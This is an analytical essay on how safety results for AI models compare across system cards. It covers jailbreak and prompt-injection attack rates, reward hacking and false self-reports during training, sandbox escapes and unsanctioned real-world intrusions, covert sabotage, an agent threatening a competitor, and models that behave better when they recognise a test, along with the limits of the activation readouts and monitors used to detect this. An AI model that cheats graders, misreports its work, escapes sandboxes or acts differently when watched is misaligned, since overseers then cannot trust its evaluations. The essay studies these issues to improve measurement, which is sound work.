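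The result in the last row of the table has a different cause. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but by September Anthropic was testing Fable 5 as its users receive it, with classifiers that hand some requests about cybersecurity or biology to an older model. On the coding test, Opus 4.8 handled 99% of the Fable 5 requests that received a valid response, so the 9.70% figure almost entirely measures Opus 4.8. Similarly, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 9.26%, but no attack succeeded on the 369 requests it answered itself. Users of the product need the overall rate, but comparing the new model's safety with the old one's requires the rate for requests the new model answered itself.

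The September card also introduced another coding attacker, stronger than the one from May. Anthropic reported results from both, which makes this a proper overlap run.

| Model | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 looks much more robust than Fable 5.1 under the old attacker and much less robust under the new one. The older fallback model also complicates this comparison, because it answered about 95% of Fable 5.1's requests in the first test and 64% in the second. Even so, the two columns show how badly a comparison across different attackers could mislead. Anthropic plans to use the new attacker for its main coding test from now on. Without the overlap run, a reader could have compared the next card's results with 9.26% and concluded that the models had become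 several times easier to attack.

Sometimes matching figures come from different tests. Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5 in September both had an attack success rate of 4.8% on tool-use benchmarks run with Gray Swan. The Mythos 5 figure is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 attempts on an older benchmark. The Opus 5 figure is the chance of success within 15 attempts on that benchmark's replacement, which covers more kinds of task.

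### Re-testing the older models

Anthropic addresses the worry about changing tests well. For each new model, it also runs the current audit on several predecessors, with the same scenarios, investigators and judge, so its main claims don't rely on earlier system cards. A harder scenario or a stricter judge then affects every model in the comparison.

In April, Anthropic also checked whether the choice of investigator and judge affected the result. It ran one set of sessions with a version of Opus 4.6 in both roles and another with Mythos Preview in both. Mythos Preview was far better at provoking bad behaviour as investigator, so the two sets produced different findings. But Mythos Preview never scored significantly worse than an older model in one set and significantly better than that model on the same measure in the other. The company concluded that the new model's improvement "largely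 reflects genuine progress", and this check supports that conclusion fairly strongly.

Both of those judges were Anthropic models, but the company also ran a test that included outside judges. Anthropic ran Petri, its public audit tool, on models from several developers, with 362 sessions for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 acted as investigators, and three judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored every transcript. An early version of Mythos Preview ranked first or close to it on the safety measures, although Anthropic believed this version was weaker than the final model.

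Re-testing works less well when developers build a test from the failures of older models, as OpenAI did with its test for disallowed content. Gray Swan similarly trained its May attacker against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. In June, Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.6's attack rate was likely to be higher for that reason and was "not directly comparable" with the other models' rates.

The behavioural audit has a milder form of this problem. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which an earlier model did something reckless. Anthropic acknowledges that a new model that behaves equally badly, but in different situations, would look better than it is. To limit this bias in a separate test of destructive actions, Anthropic used sessions in which Opus 4.6 had misbehaved and others in which versions of Mythos Preview had. It stopped each session just before the destructive step and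 let both models continue. Mythos Preview was less destructive in both sets of sessions, but the size of its advantage depended heavily on which set was used, so the test is much better evidence that Mythos Preview improved than of how much.

Re-testing also exposes old mistakes. While preparing the September results, Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the Claude 5 models reason first. The "without thinking" figures for those models in the earlier cards are wrong, and Anthropic has since corrected the setting and published new ones.

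Scores from separate cards are still not comparable. Each audit covers only a few recent predecessors, so tracing a trend from 2025 to the end of 2026 requires combining results from several cards, and the scenarios, investigators or judge may have changed between cards. The next change of judge could also affect scores, because Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. Anthropic had not seen this in a model since Opus 4.7.

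OpenAI and Google re-test older models to some extent. OpenAI's December 2025 update re-tested them for jailbreaks but did not re-measure GPT-5's deception rate. Google publishes only the differences from the previous model, which presumably means it ran both models on the current tests. Publishing only differences keeps readers from making bad comparisons across cards, but it also hides how common the failures are. Gemini 3.6 Flash's fall of 5.45 percentage points could be from 50% to about 45%, or from 6% to nearly zero.

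### Rates measured during training

Anthropic also measures how its models behave during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Each attempt is called an episode, and each task takes place in an environment, such as a simulated computer with files and programs. The Mythos 5.1 card reports how often a classifier caught models using or searching for credentials they should not have had, such as someone else's password. The result depends heavily on which environments are counted.

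| Environments | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, already in use for the earliest models compared | no episodes flagged | below 0.01% of episodes |
| Mythos 5.1's full training mix | 0.43% of episodes | no equivalent figure |
| Separate test with a login screen and no password supplied | 100% of tasks | 100% of tasks |

The fixed set gives the fairest comparison between models because they all get the same tasks. It rules out a large deterioration on those tasks, but it can't show an improvement because every model's rate is already close to zero. A count of zero also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If a classifier flags nothing in N episodes, the flagged rate could still be as high as about 3/N (with 95% confidence). With 30,000 episodes, that limit would be 0.01%, the same as the ceiling Anthropic gives for the other models.

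Mythos 5.1 went after credentials in about one in 230 episodes (0.43%) across the full training mix. The mix included newer environments that earlier models never had, so this rate can't show that the new model is worse. It is more than forty times the earlier models' 0.01%, but the difference in tasks could account for the entire increase. Suppose the model misused credentials only in the newer environments. Its rate there would be 4.3% if they supplied a tenth of the episodes, or 0.86% if they supplied half. The 0.43% also includes attempts that failed and cases in which the model stopped or corrected itself.

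Anthropic's third test suggests that much of the difference comes from how much opportunity the models had to misbehave. Some computer-use environments had shown the model a login screen without giving it a password, and had rewarded it for guessing one. Staff noticed this during training and built a separate test from environments without this fault. Every production Claude model tried to get credentials on every task. In about 20% of attempts, Mythos 5.1 went further and hacked the simulated computer in more serious ways. So the older models also sought credentials, but they had little opportunity to do so in the fixed set. This test can't rank the models on credential-seeking either, because they all scored 100%.

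The evidence on false self-reports is better because it comes from shared environments and one judge for all the models. A second classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. It flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. A change of judge or tasks therefore can't explain the 69% fall from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1.

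Unequal sensitivity could still explain part of the fall. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it would miss false reports from a model that had learned to make them more subtly. But if the true rate had stayed the same, then, ignoring false alarms, the share of false reports the classifier caught would have to be less than a third as large for Mythos 5.1 as for Opus 4.6. Such a large drop in sensitivity is possible, but the behavioural audit, which uses different scenarios, also found that Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims to have finished a task than previous models. Together, these results are good evidence of a real improvement.

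The improvement seems to have come mostly before Mythos 5.1, since at least one other recent model had a rate as low as 0.16%. It is also narrow, because Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when instructed to and the harm seemed low. There is good evidence that Claude models now report their own work more honestly, but not that they have become more honest in general.

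The third classifier measured successful cheating, in which a model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward for it. In a large family of coding environments, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models and about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models, the classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Rewarded cheating therefore fell by at least half, while attempts fell by less than a third. This may be because earning a reward also depends on the environment's defences. If engineers close a loophole, successful cheating falls even if the model tries just as often.

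### Incidents found by looking back

A new model can also look worse because testers have only just learned what to look for. An outside partner evaluated Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the model away from other systems, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that retrieved files from outside the sandbox when the compiler processed it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same in that evaluation.

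Without that search, the record would have shown an escape by the new model and none by its predecessor. The earlier case it found removes this apparent decline in safety, but Anthropic gives no rates, so readers can't tell whether one model escaped more often. Opus 5 has no recorded escape here only because the partner tested it after closing the hole. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity. It also mentioned two other observations by outside partners that it could not describe without their approval, so the incidents described in a card are not a full count.

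The same card describes how Anthropic tests new training environments for loopholes that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. The company had used older, less capable models for this, and those models missed some loopholes. It then improved the process but did not recheck the older environments. When staff later audited every computer-use environment in the training mix, they found that about half rewarded hacking or left an obvious way to do it. Earlier cards could not have reported loopholes that nobody had found, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence that earlier models trained in cleaner conditions.

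Counts of more serious incidents also depend on which tests are searched. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of tests with internet access. In August, staff searched that set and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

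Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search method. A method that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

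Anthropic learned of another problem with Mythos 5 after publishing its June card. The card had reported "few examples of even debatably-concerning behavior" among actions the model took on its own initiative. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed an incident from tests in which it asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The findings come from very different conditions, so neither refutes the other, but the June audit gave readers little reason to expect the August result.

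In response to incidents like these, Anthropic added the new measures of sandbox escape and related behaviour to its September audit. It also tested the older models on them and found that Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox about as often as Opus 5 and significantly less often than Mythos 5.

The incidents also led Anthropic to change its description of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after the disclosures. The disclosures were about earlier models, and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the audit, but someone following only the risk labels might conclude that Mythos 5.1 is more dangerous.

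Monitoring of real use inside Anthropic doesn't yet settle such questions. The July and September cards both report that attempts to get round classifiers and similar restrictions made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, a figure too coarse to show a trend. In September, the company judged that Fable 5.1 probably circumvented restrictions less often than Mythos 5. It also thought Fable 5.1 might misstate a user's wishes to other AI agents slightly more often, but could not rule out that changes to Anthropic's safeguards and instructions had caused this.

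### Outside tests of several releases

Gray Swan's older tool-use benchmark, which has 19 scenarios, is one of the few tests used across several releases. The rates below are the chance that at least one of 100 attack attempts succeeds. They come from the May and June cards, for which Anthropic and Gray Swan tested the models with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Attack success within 100 attempts |
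|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 15.9% |
| Mythos Preview | 6.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 6.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 4.8% |

The newest model in the table is the most robust, but Opus 4.8 was less robust than Opus 4.7. In a one-week contest, expert attackers competed for prizes without knowing which model they were attacking, and Opus 4.8 again ranked between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Live attackers can adapt, so the agreement suggests that the decline was not specific to an old set of attacks.

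Gray Swan's newer benchmark shows a clearer gain. In September, Anthropic reported that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at rates of 6.5% for Fable 5, 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is among the best supported in these cards, because both models faced the same benchmark and the gain remains after excluding runs that a fallback model answered. Attacks succeeded on 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 handled itself and on 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 did.

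Outside testers have also found declines that Anthropic's main audit did not show. For the April card, Anthropic gave an external partner early access to Mythos Preview. The partner started each model partway through a task, with a transcript in which it had already begun to undermine AI safety research, and recorded whether it continued.

| Model | Continued to undermine the research | Of those, visible output did not match the reasoning |
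|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 12% | 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 7% | – |

When the two columns are combined, the early Mythos Preview covertly continued the sabotage in about 8% of runs, compared with about 0.15% for Opus 4.6. Yet Anthropic's own audit found the final model better than its predecessors on nearly every safety measure. The results are compatible because the partner's test began with misconduct already under way. No model started such sabotage unprompted. How much the decline matters depends on how often a deployed model would end up continuing someone else's sabotage, which the partner did not claim to know.

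Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported another decline. It had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a vending machine business, competing against Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and told the models that only the most profitable would keep running. Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies to dictate its prices. Andon had already found Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 more aggressive than earlier Claude models, so this was a second increase in aggression. Anthropic expected the final version to behave at least modestly better, but Andon did not have access to it. Anthropic's own testing of long competitions between several AI agents was still limited, and results on a broad audit with few such scenarios could improve from one release to the next while this behaviour got worse.

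## Reading internal states as a new kind of detection

A judge that reads only a transcript can't always tell whether a model behaved well because it tends to or because it had recognised a test. To find out, Anthropic also reads the model's internal activations. By November 2026 it was publishing the results as percentages for several models at once, which makes it easy to read them as a trend.

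### From activations to a score

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, at each token (a word or part of a word). The model uses these numbers to choose its next words, but people can't read them directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that Anthropic used to read the activations of Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The tool consists of two additional language models. The verbaliser writes a short description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

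Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description directly. Instead, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, and train the verbaliser to write more like it. They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

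A score of 0 means the descriptions do no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The tools in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

An investigator, which is a version of Claude, reads each transcript together with these descriptions and looks for places where the internal state contradicts the model's visible reasoning or contains something the reasoning leaves out. For the July and September cards, Anthropic ran the investigator on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of each model. Claude then grouped the findings into themes, and people reviewed them. This procedure finds good examples but can't give a rate for the whole audit, because flagged transcripts aren't typical.

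The November card for Mythos 5.2 quantifies the findings. As cheema describes it, the investigator reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. A score of 1 means the readouts show no trace of the state in question. Scores of 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak, or the state is present but not linked to anything the model did. Scores of 6 or higher mean the readouts link the state to a particular choice or action, and Anthropic reports the share of transcripts in this range.

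### States that behaviour did not reveal

One scenario in the September card simulated many months of conversation with a user who had become heavily dependent on the model. Mythos 5.1 handled it well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly pointing them towards friends, family and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned a grader, yet the readouts described it as a "reward-model scoring example" and "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". A judge with only the transcript would have given the model full credit. The readouts make its conduct weaker evidence of how it would treat a real user, though they don't show that the conduct was insincere.

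In another case, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way of running code. The readouts at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A careful reader could have caught the false claim from the transcript alone, but the readout adds evidence that the model was not simply confused.

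A white-box review therefore resembles the new scans in oncology, which found metastases that caused no symptoms. It can also find internal states that don't matter, as a scan can find a harmless cancer. The cut-off of 6 is meant to address this by excluding states with no link to the model's actions.

Better readouts could produce a true Will Rogers effect. Suppose a developer divides 100 transcripts into 60 with no sign of evaluation awareness, with an average misbehaviour score of 4, and 40 with signs of it, with an average of 2. An improved readout then detects awareness in ten more transcripts, which average 3. Moving them raises the unaware group's average to 4.2 and the aware group's to 2.2, so the model looks worse in both groups, while the overall average stays at 3.2. The developer might well want to publish only the unaware group's average, as the best guide to real use, but that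 figure would change with every improvement in the readout.

As the visible reasoning of some frontier models becomes less informative, detection can get worse from one release to the next, and white-box methods matter more.

### What the November figures measure

cheema gives the shares of audit transcripts that scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness:

| Model | Released | Transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
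|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | 43% |

The 11-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would be statistically significant with only 400 transcripts per model. The gap between 35% and 36% would not be significant even if each model had 4,000.

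By Anthropic's definition, a transcript scores 6 only if the model recognises the test and lets that recognition affect a choice that matters. A transcript in which the model recognised the test but acted exactly as it would have anyway should score 5 or less. Mythos 5.2 could therefore recognise well over 43% of its tests, the figure given in the table. The table's figure could also rise between two models that recognise tests equally often, if the newer one acts on the recognition more.

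cheema criticises the card on both points. The wording and the incomplete results leave it unclear how common awareness is, and Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. cheema separates awareness from what the post calls evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognise every test and still be safe to judge by its test results if it were invariant. The criticism is fair, because a score of 6 is already a claim about cause and effect. The judge infers from the readouts that awareness shaped a choice, but it has not seen what the model would have done without that awareness.

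The themes in the September card show why the direction of awareness's effect matters. In some transcripts, Mythos 5.1 internally treated the situation as a test, never said so, and behaved well. In others, it took the environment to be fake and the test to be about whether it would refuse, but complied anyway. Both kinds could count towards the same percentage, although awareness may have made the model look better in the first and worse in the second.

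### Model, readout or definition

A change in definition is the least likely explanation for the rise. The white-box sections of the July and September cards contain no such shares, so Anthropic presumably scored the older models for the November comparison, with one definition and one judge. If it had used different judges, a small difference in strictness could have produced the rise. For example, if 32% of Opus 5's transcripts scored 6 or more and another 11% scored exactly 5, a judge that scored each transcript one point higher would have reported 43% for Opus 5 too.

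The readout is harder to rule out, because developers can't reuse one on a new model as a hospital reuses a scanner on a new patient. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both the verbaliser and the reconstructor as copies of the model being read, then train them on its activations, so each new model needs a new readout. The descriptions also become more informative as training goes on. If Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2's readout longer or better, it could detect awareness that Opus 5's readout would miss, even if the two models were equally aware. The same question arises for any tool that researchers fit to each model separately, whether or not all four readouts in the November comparison came from this method.

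Two readouts with similar reconstruction scores may still differ in how often their descriptions are true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A readout normally starts its training on summaries that Claude writes of short texts. One readout in the test started this way, and the other started on summaries that Claude had made deliberately false. After full training, the normal readout explained 70% of the variance in the activations and the other explained 68%. Most of the claims that each readout made about the text were implausible, but the share was 92.4% for the normal readout and 99.3% for the other.

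A likely reason is that the reconstructor needs only a few accurate details, especially the last words of the text, and can ignore the rest. Anthropic's readout for Opus 4.6 explained only 61% of the variance but was far more truthful than either of these. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 24% of its claims about details. The study shows that a developer can't establish that two readouts are equally good by comparing their reconstruction scores. It covers one small, fairly old model and a small training set, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's readouts are unreliable.

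One reason to take the awareness findings more seriously than the average claim is that "this is a test" is a theme rather than a detail. Investigators can also look for repetition, since claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their readouts showed awareness more often on test transcripts than on real use, and less often after they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. These results support their conclusion that the method can identify unspoken awareness, but do not show that it identifies the same share of cases in every model.

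Similar checks on each model could distinguish between the explanations. Developers could estimate each readout's false alarm rate by running it on conversations from real use, where a model should seldom think it is being tested. They could estimate its sensitivity with prompts that state that the situation is a test. They could also have both models read the same stored transcript, since in a normal audit each model steers the conversation differently and may end up in more or less artificial situations. If the readouts did equally well on these checks and the newer model still showed more awareness, the rise would reflect a change in the model.

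A longer trend would also span a change of tool, because Anthropic used a different one earlier in the year. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that Anthropic read Mythos Preview in April with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a fixed set of learned concepts, such as "avoiding suspicion". A sparse autoencoder can find only the concepts in its set, while a verbaliser can write anything, including things that are false. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that the verbaliser's descriptions depend on which layer of the model researchers examine. The same commentary reports that the newer method found signs that the model recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. That figure isn't comparable with the 32% to 43% above, because it comes from different tasks and counts awareness whether or not it affected anything.

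Counting what models say about being tested doesn't need a separate readout, but it has its own problems. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 did in the behavioural audit. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, rather than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card* reports that Anthropic's main measure found more spoken awareness of being tested in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, while its Petri tool found the opposite. Anthropic trusted its main measure.

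In September, Mythos 5.1 mentioned being tested about as often as previous models did. This is consistent with the small gap between the white-box figures for Mythos 5.1 (35%) and Opus 5 (32%), but it supports them only weakly, because a model can become more aware of tests without mentioning them more often.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Researchers can learn more directly what a model's awareness of being tested does by removing it. They first find a pattern in the activations that distinguishes situations the model takes to be tests from those it takes to be real. They then subtract that pattern while the model repeats the same scenarios, and score its behaviour as before. If the model misbehaves more, awareness had been reducing its misbehaviour.

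Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression led to "modest increases in certain forms" of misbehaviour, so the normal audit had made the model look somewhat better than it was. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR, an outside evaluator, made evaluation awareness its main concern about the alignment assessment of Opus 4.6. METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

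The Mythos Preview assessment also included the experiment, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, and Anthropic ran it for Opus 4.7 as well. The white-box sections for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 report no such experiment, and cheema's main complaint is that it is missing for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has therefore reported rising awareness in its recent models without the matching series of measurements of that awareness's effect needed to compare generations.

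Suppose an audit finds a misbehaviour rate of 3.0% in an old model and 2.0% in a new one, but the rates are 3.3% and 3.0% when the models' awareness of being tested is suppressed. The apparent improvement would shrink from a third to about 9%. If suppression raised both rates by the same factor, the improvement would still be a third.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* steered several open-weight models towards and away from test awareness, on both realistic and hypothetical tasks. It found that awareness significantly affected how the models handled safety-related tasks, and that the effect differed between models. A result from one generation is therefore a poor guide to the next.

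Suppression is also imprecise. To make Opus 4.6 plan to end a rhyming couplet on "mouse" instead of "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of an activation and steered the model with the difference. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. An attempt to remove test awareness could likewise leave some of it in place or disturb something else. If the model still remarks on being tested, some awareness remains. To check for other damage, researchers can subtract an unrelated pattern of the same size and confirm that behaviour changes less. If suppression works more completely on the old model than on the new one, the comparison under suppression is also not equally sensitive for both models.

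### How awareness distorts a comparison

The rise in awareness from 32% to 43% matters less than whether models respond to it differently. Suppose that two models would each misbehave in 4% of sessions if they never recognised a test, and that recognition is equally likely in every kind of scenario. The table gives the misbehaviour rate that an otherwise perfect audit would report.

| Effect of recognising the test | Old model, aware in 32% of sessions | New model, aware in 43% of sessions | Apparent change |
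|---|---|---|---|
| Halves misbehaviour in both models | 3.36% | 3.14% | 7% fall |
| Stops misbehaviour in both models | 2.72% | 2.28% | 16% fall |
| Doubles misbehaviour in both models | 5.28% | 5.72% | 8% rise |
| No effect in the old model, stops misbehaviour in the new one | 4.00% | 2.28% | 43% fall |

When both models respond in the same way, the extra awareness changes the comparison by at most 16%, which is too little to explain the largest improvements in Anthropic's cards. When only the new model responds, the same audit shows a fall of 43% between two models that are equally dangerous in real use. The error could be even larger if models recognise the most extreme scenarios most easily, since those often give the greatest opportunity to misbehave.

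*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment suggesting that this kind of difference has appeared between two recent generations. The test was a honeypot, a scenario built to tempt a model into cheating. In one version, the prompt began, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
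|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's general-access version of Mythos 5.2. It cheated 40% less often than Fable 5.1 without the added line and 87% less often with it. Measured against the unlabelled test, the labelled test detected 93% of Fable 5.1's cheating but only 21% of Fable 5.2's. Awareness may also explain some of the 40% drop, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the honeypot without being told.

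On a wider set of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but Fable 5.2 did cheat on a task that had exploitable flaws and was not designed as a honeypot. peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. peralice calls all of this very tentative. The work took a couple of days, and the added line was the most telling of several changes tried in an earlier post. The result justifies repeating the experiment on Anthropic's own audit, but does not yet justify discounting that audit's findings.

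OpenAI has found the opposite pattern. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In a follow-up experiment, telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

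The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The line peralice added announced a test and also described the benchmark as measuring behaviour, which is close to stating its purpose. Fable 5.2 may have responded to that description. If so, counting how often models recognise a test misses the more important fact of what they think it measures. An investigator that already reads the activations could record that too, and a developer could then compare two models on the scenarios whose purpose neither had guessed.

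## When the risk levels themselves are redefined

Even if a developer measured each of its models perfectly, the risk level it published for a model could still change while the model stayed the same, because the developer also defines the levels.

### How a model gets its level

The largest AI developers set their thresholds and the corresponding safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the most severe risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. The first is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons. Safeguards at that level include classifiers that block dangerous requests. The other three cover novel weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

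No single test score determines whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic used to specify tests in advance, but in October 2024 it began asking its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because it thought predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. A model's level therefore depends on what the model can do, what the staff know about it and how the company has worded the threshold. Rewording a threshold changes the level of any model whose abilities lie between the old threshold and the new one, much as new staging rules can change a cancer patient's stage without a new scan.

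The safeguards attached to a level can change as well. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, but kept the same name.

### Two thresholds in new words

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic reworded two of its four thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both changes.

| Threshold | Earlier wording, in summary | Current wording, in summary |
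|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The model can significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | The model can replace the scarce, world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Automated AI research | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | The model can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

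The weapons threshold changed in version 3.3, which took effect on May 26. A model now reaches it only if it enables a team to do the whole job, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world who could provide the expertise it lacks. A model that sped up such a team's planning and troubleshooting without being able to replace one of those specialists might have reached the old threshold but would not reach the new one.

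Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. It thinks scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to novel weapons. If that is right, a team without that expertise would remain stuck even if a model helped with everything else, and the old threshold could have required extra safeguards for models that added little danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many smaller barriers add up to a defence, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. If a project must clear four hurdles and has a 50% chance at each, it succeeds about 6% of the time. Help that raises each chance to 70% brings this to 24%, without replacing any specialist. But if one hurdle is finding a specialist, and the chance of that stays at 1%, the same help with the other three raises the chance of success only from about 0.1% to 0.3%. So the new wording is a reasonable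 simplification if the specialist really is that hard to do without, but it is dangerous otherwise.

Mowshowitz also objects to how Anthropic described the change. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold, but called the change a clarification in the system card for Opus 4.8. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, also records it as a clarification in its entry *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Mowshowitz is right on this point, because the change doesn't leave every model on the side of the threshold where a careful reader of the old text would have put it, as a clarification would.

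Opus 4.8 probably did not benefit from the new wording. Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to say so if the model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, and understood that this had not happened. If that is right, Opus 4.8 was below both thresholds. Mythos 5, released in June after the change, is harder to judge. Mowshowitz thought its system card showed considerable help with biological work, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it would have crossed the old threshold.

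In a later post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was milder about the new wording, calling it a reasonable primary scenario but worrying about looking only at that path.

### How much faster is AI research?

Anthropic has redefined the research threshold more often, and one model can be judged under the definitions before and after a revision. Until February 2026, the lower of two research levels was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but wrote on February 10 that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

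Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy set the threshold at doubling the pace of AI progress, which resembles the higher of the two old levels. Opus 4.6 was below the threshold both times, but it had been close to the old one and was further from the new one. A reader who saw only the two results would miss this change.

Despite the change, Anthropic produced the written case that the lower level would have required about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It had already promised such reports for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whatever its level, and published the one for Opus 4.6 the same day. The current policy calls for a similar argument under its separate threshold for misaligned systems.

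The next two revisions clarified what "doubling" means. In April, after questions from readers, Anthropic specified that the term refers to the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July, Anthropic also excluded cases where AI tools greatly speed up research that would otherwise have slowed down.

Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold yearly gain in effective scale, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold gain, or two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that progress without AI help would have slowed to threefold a year, and that AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate, because threefold growth takes two years to reach nine. This would arguably have crossed the April threshold, but it doesn't cross the July one, which also requires progress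 to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace Anthropic saw before AI contributed much.

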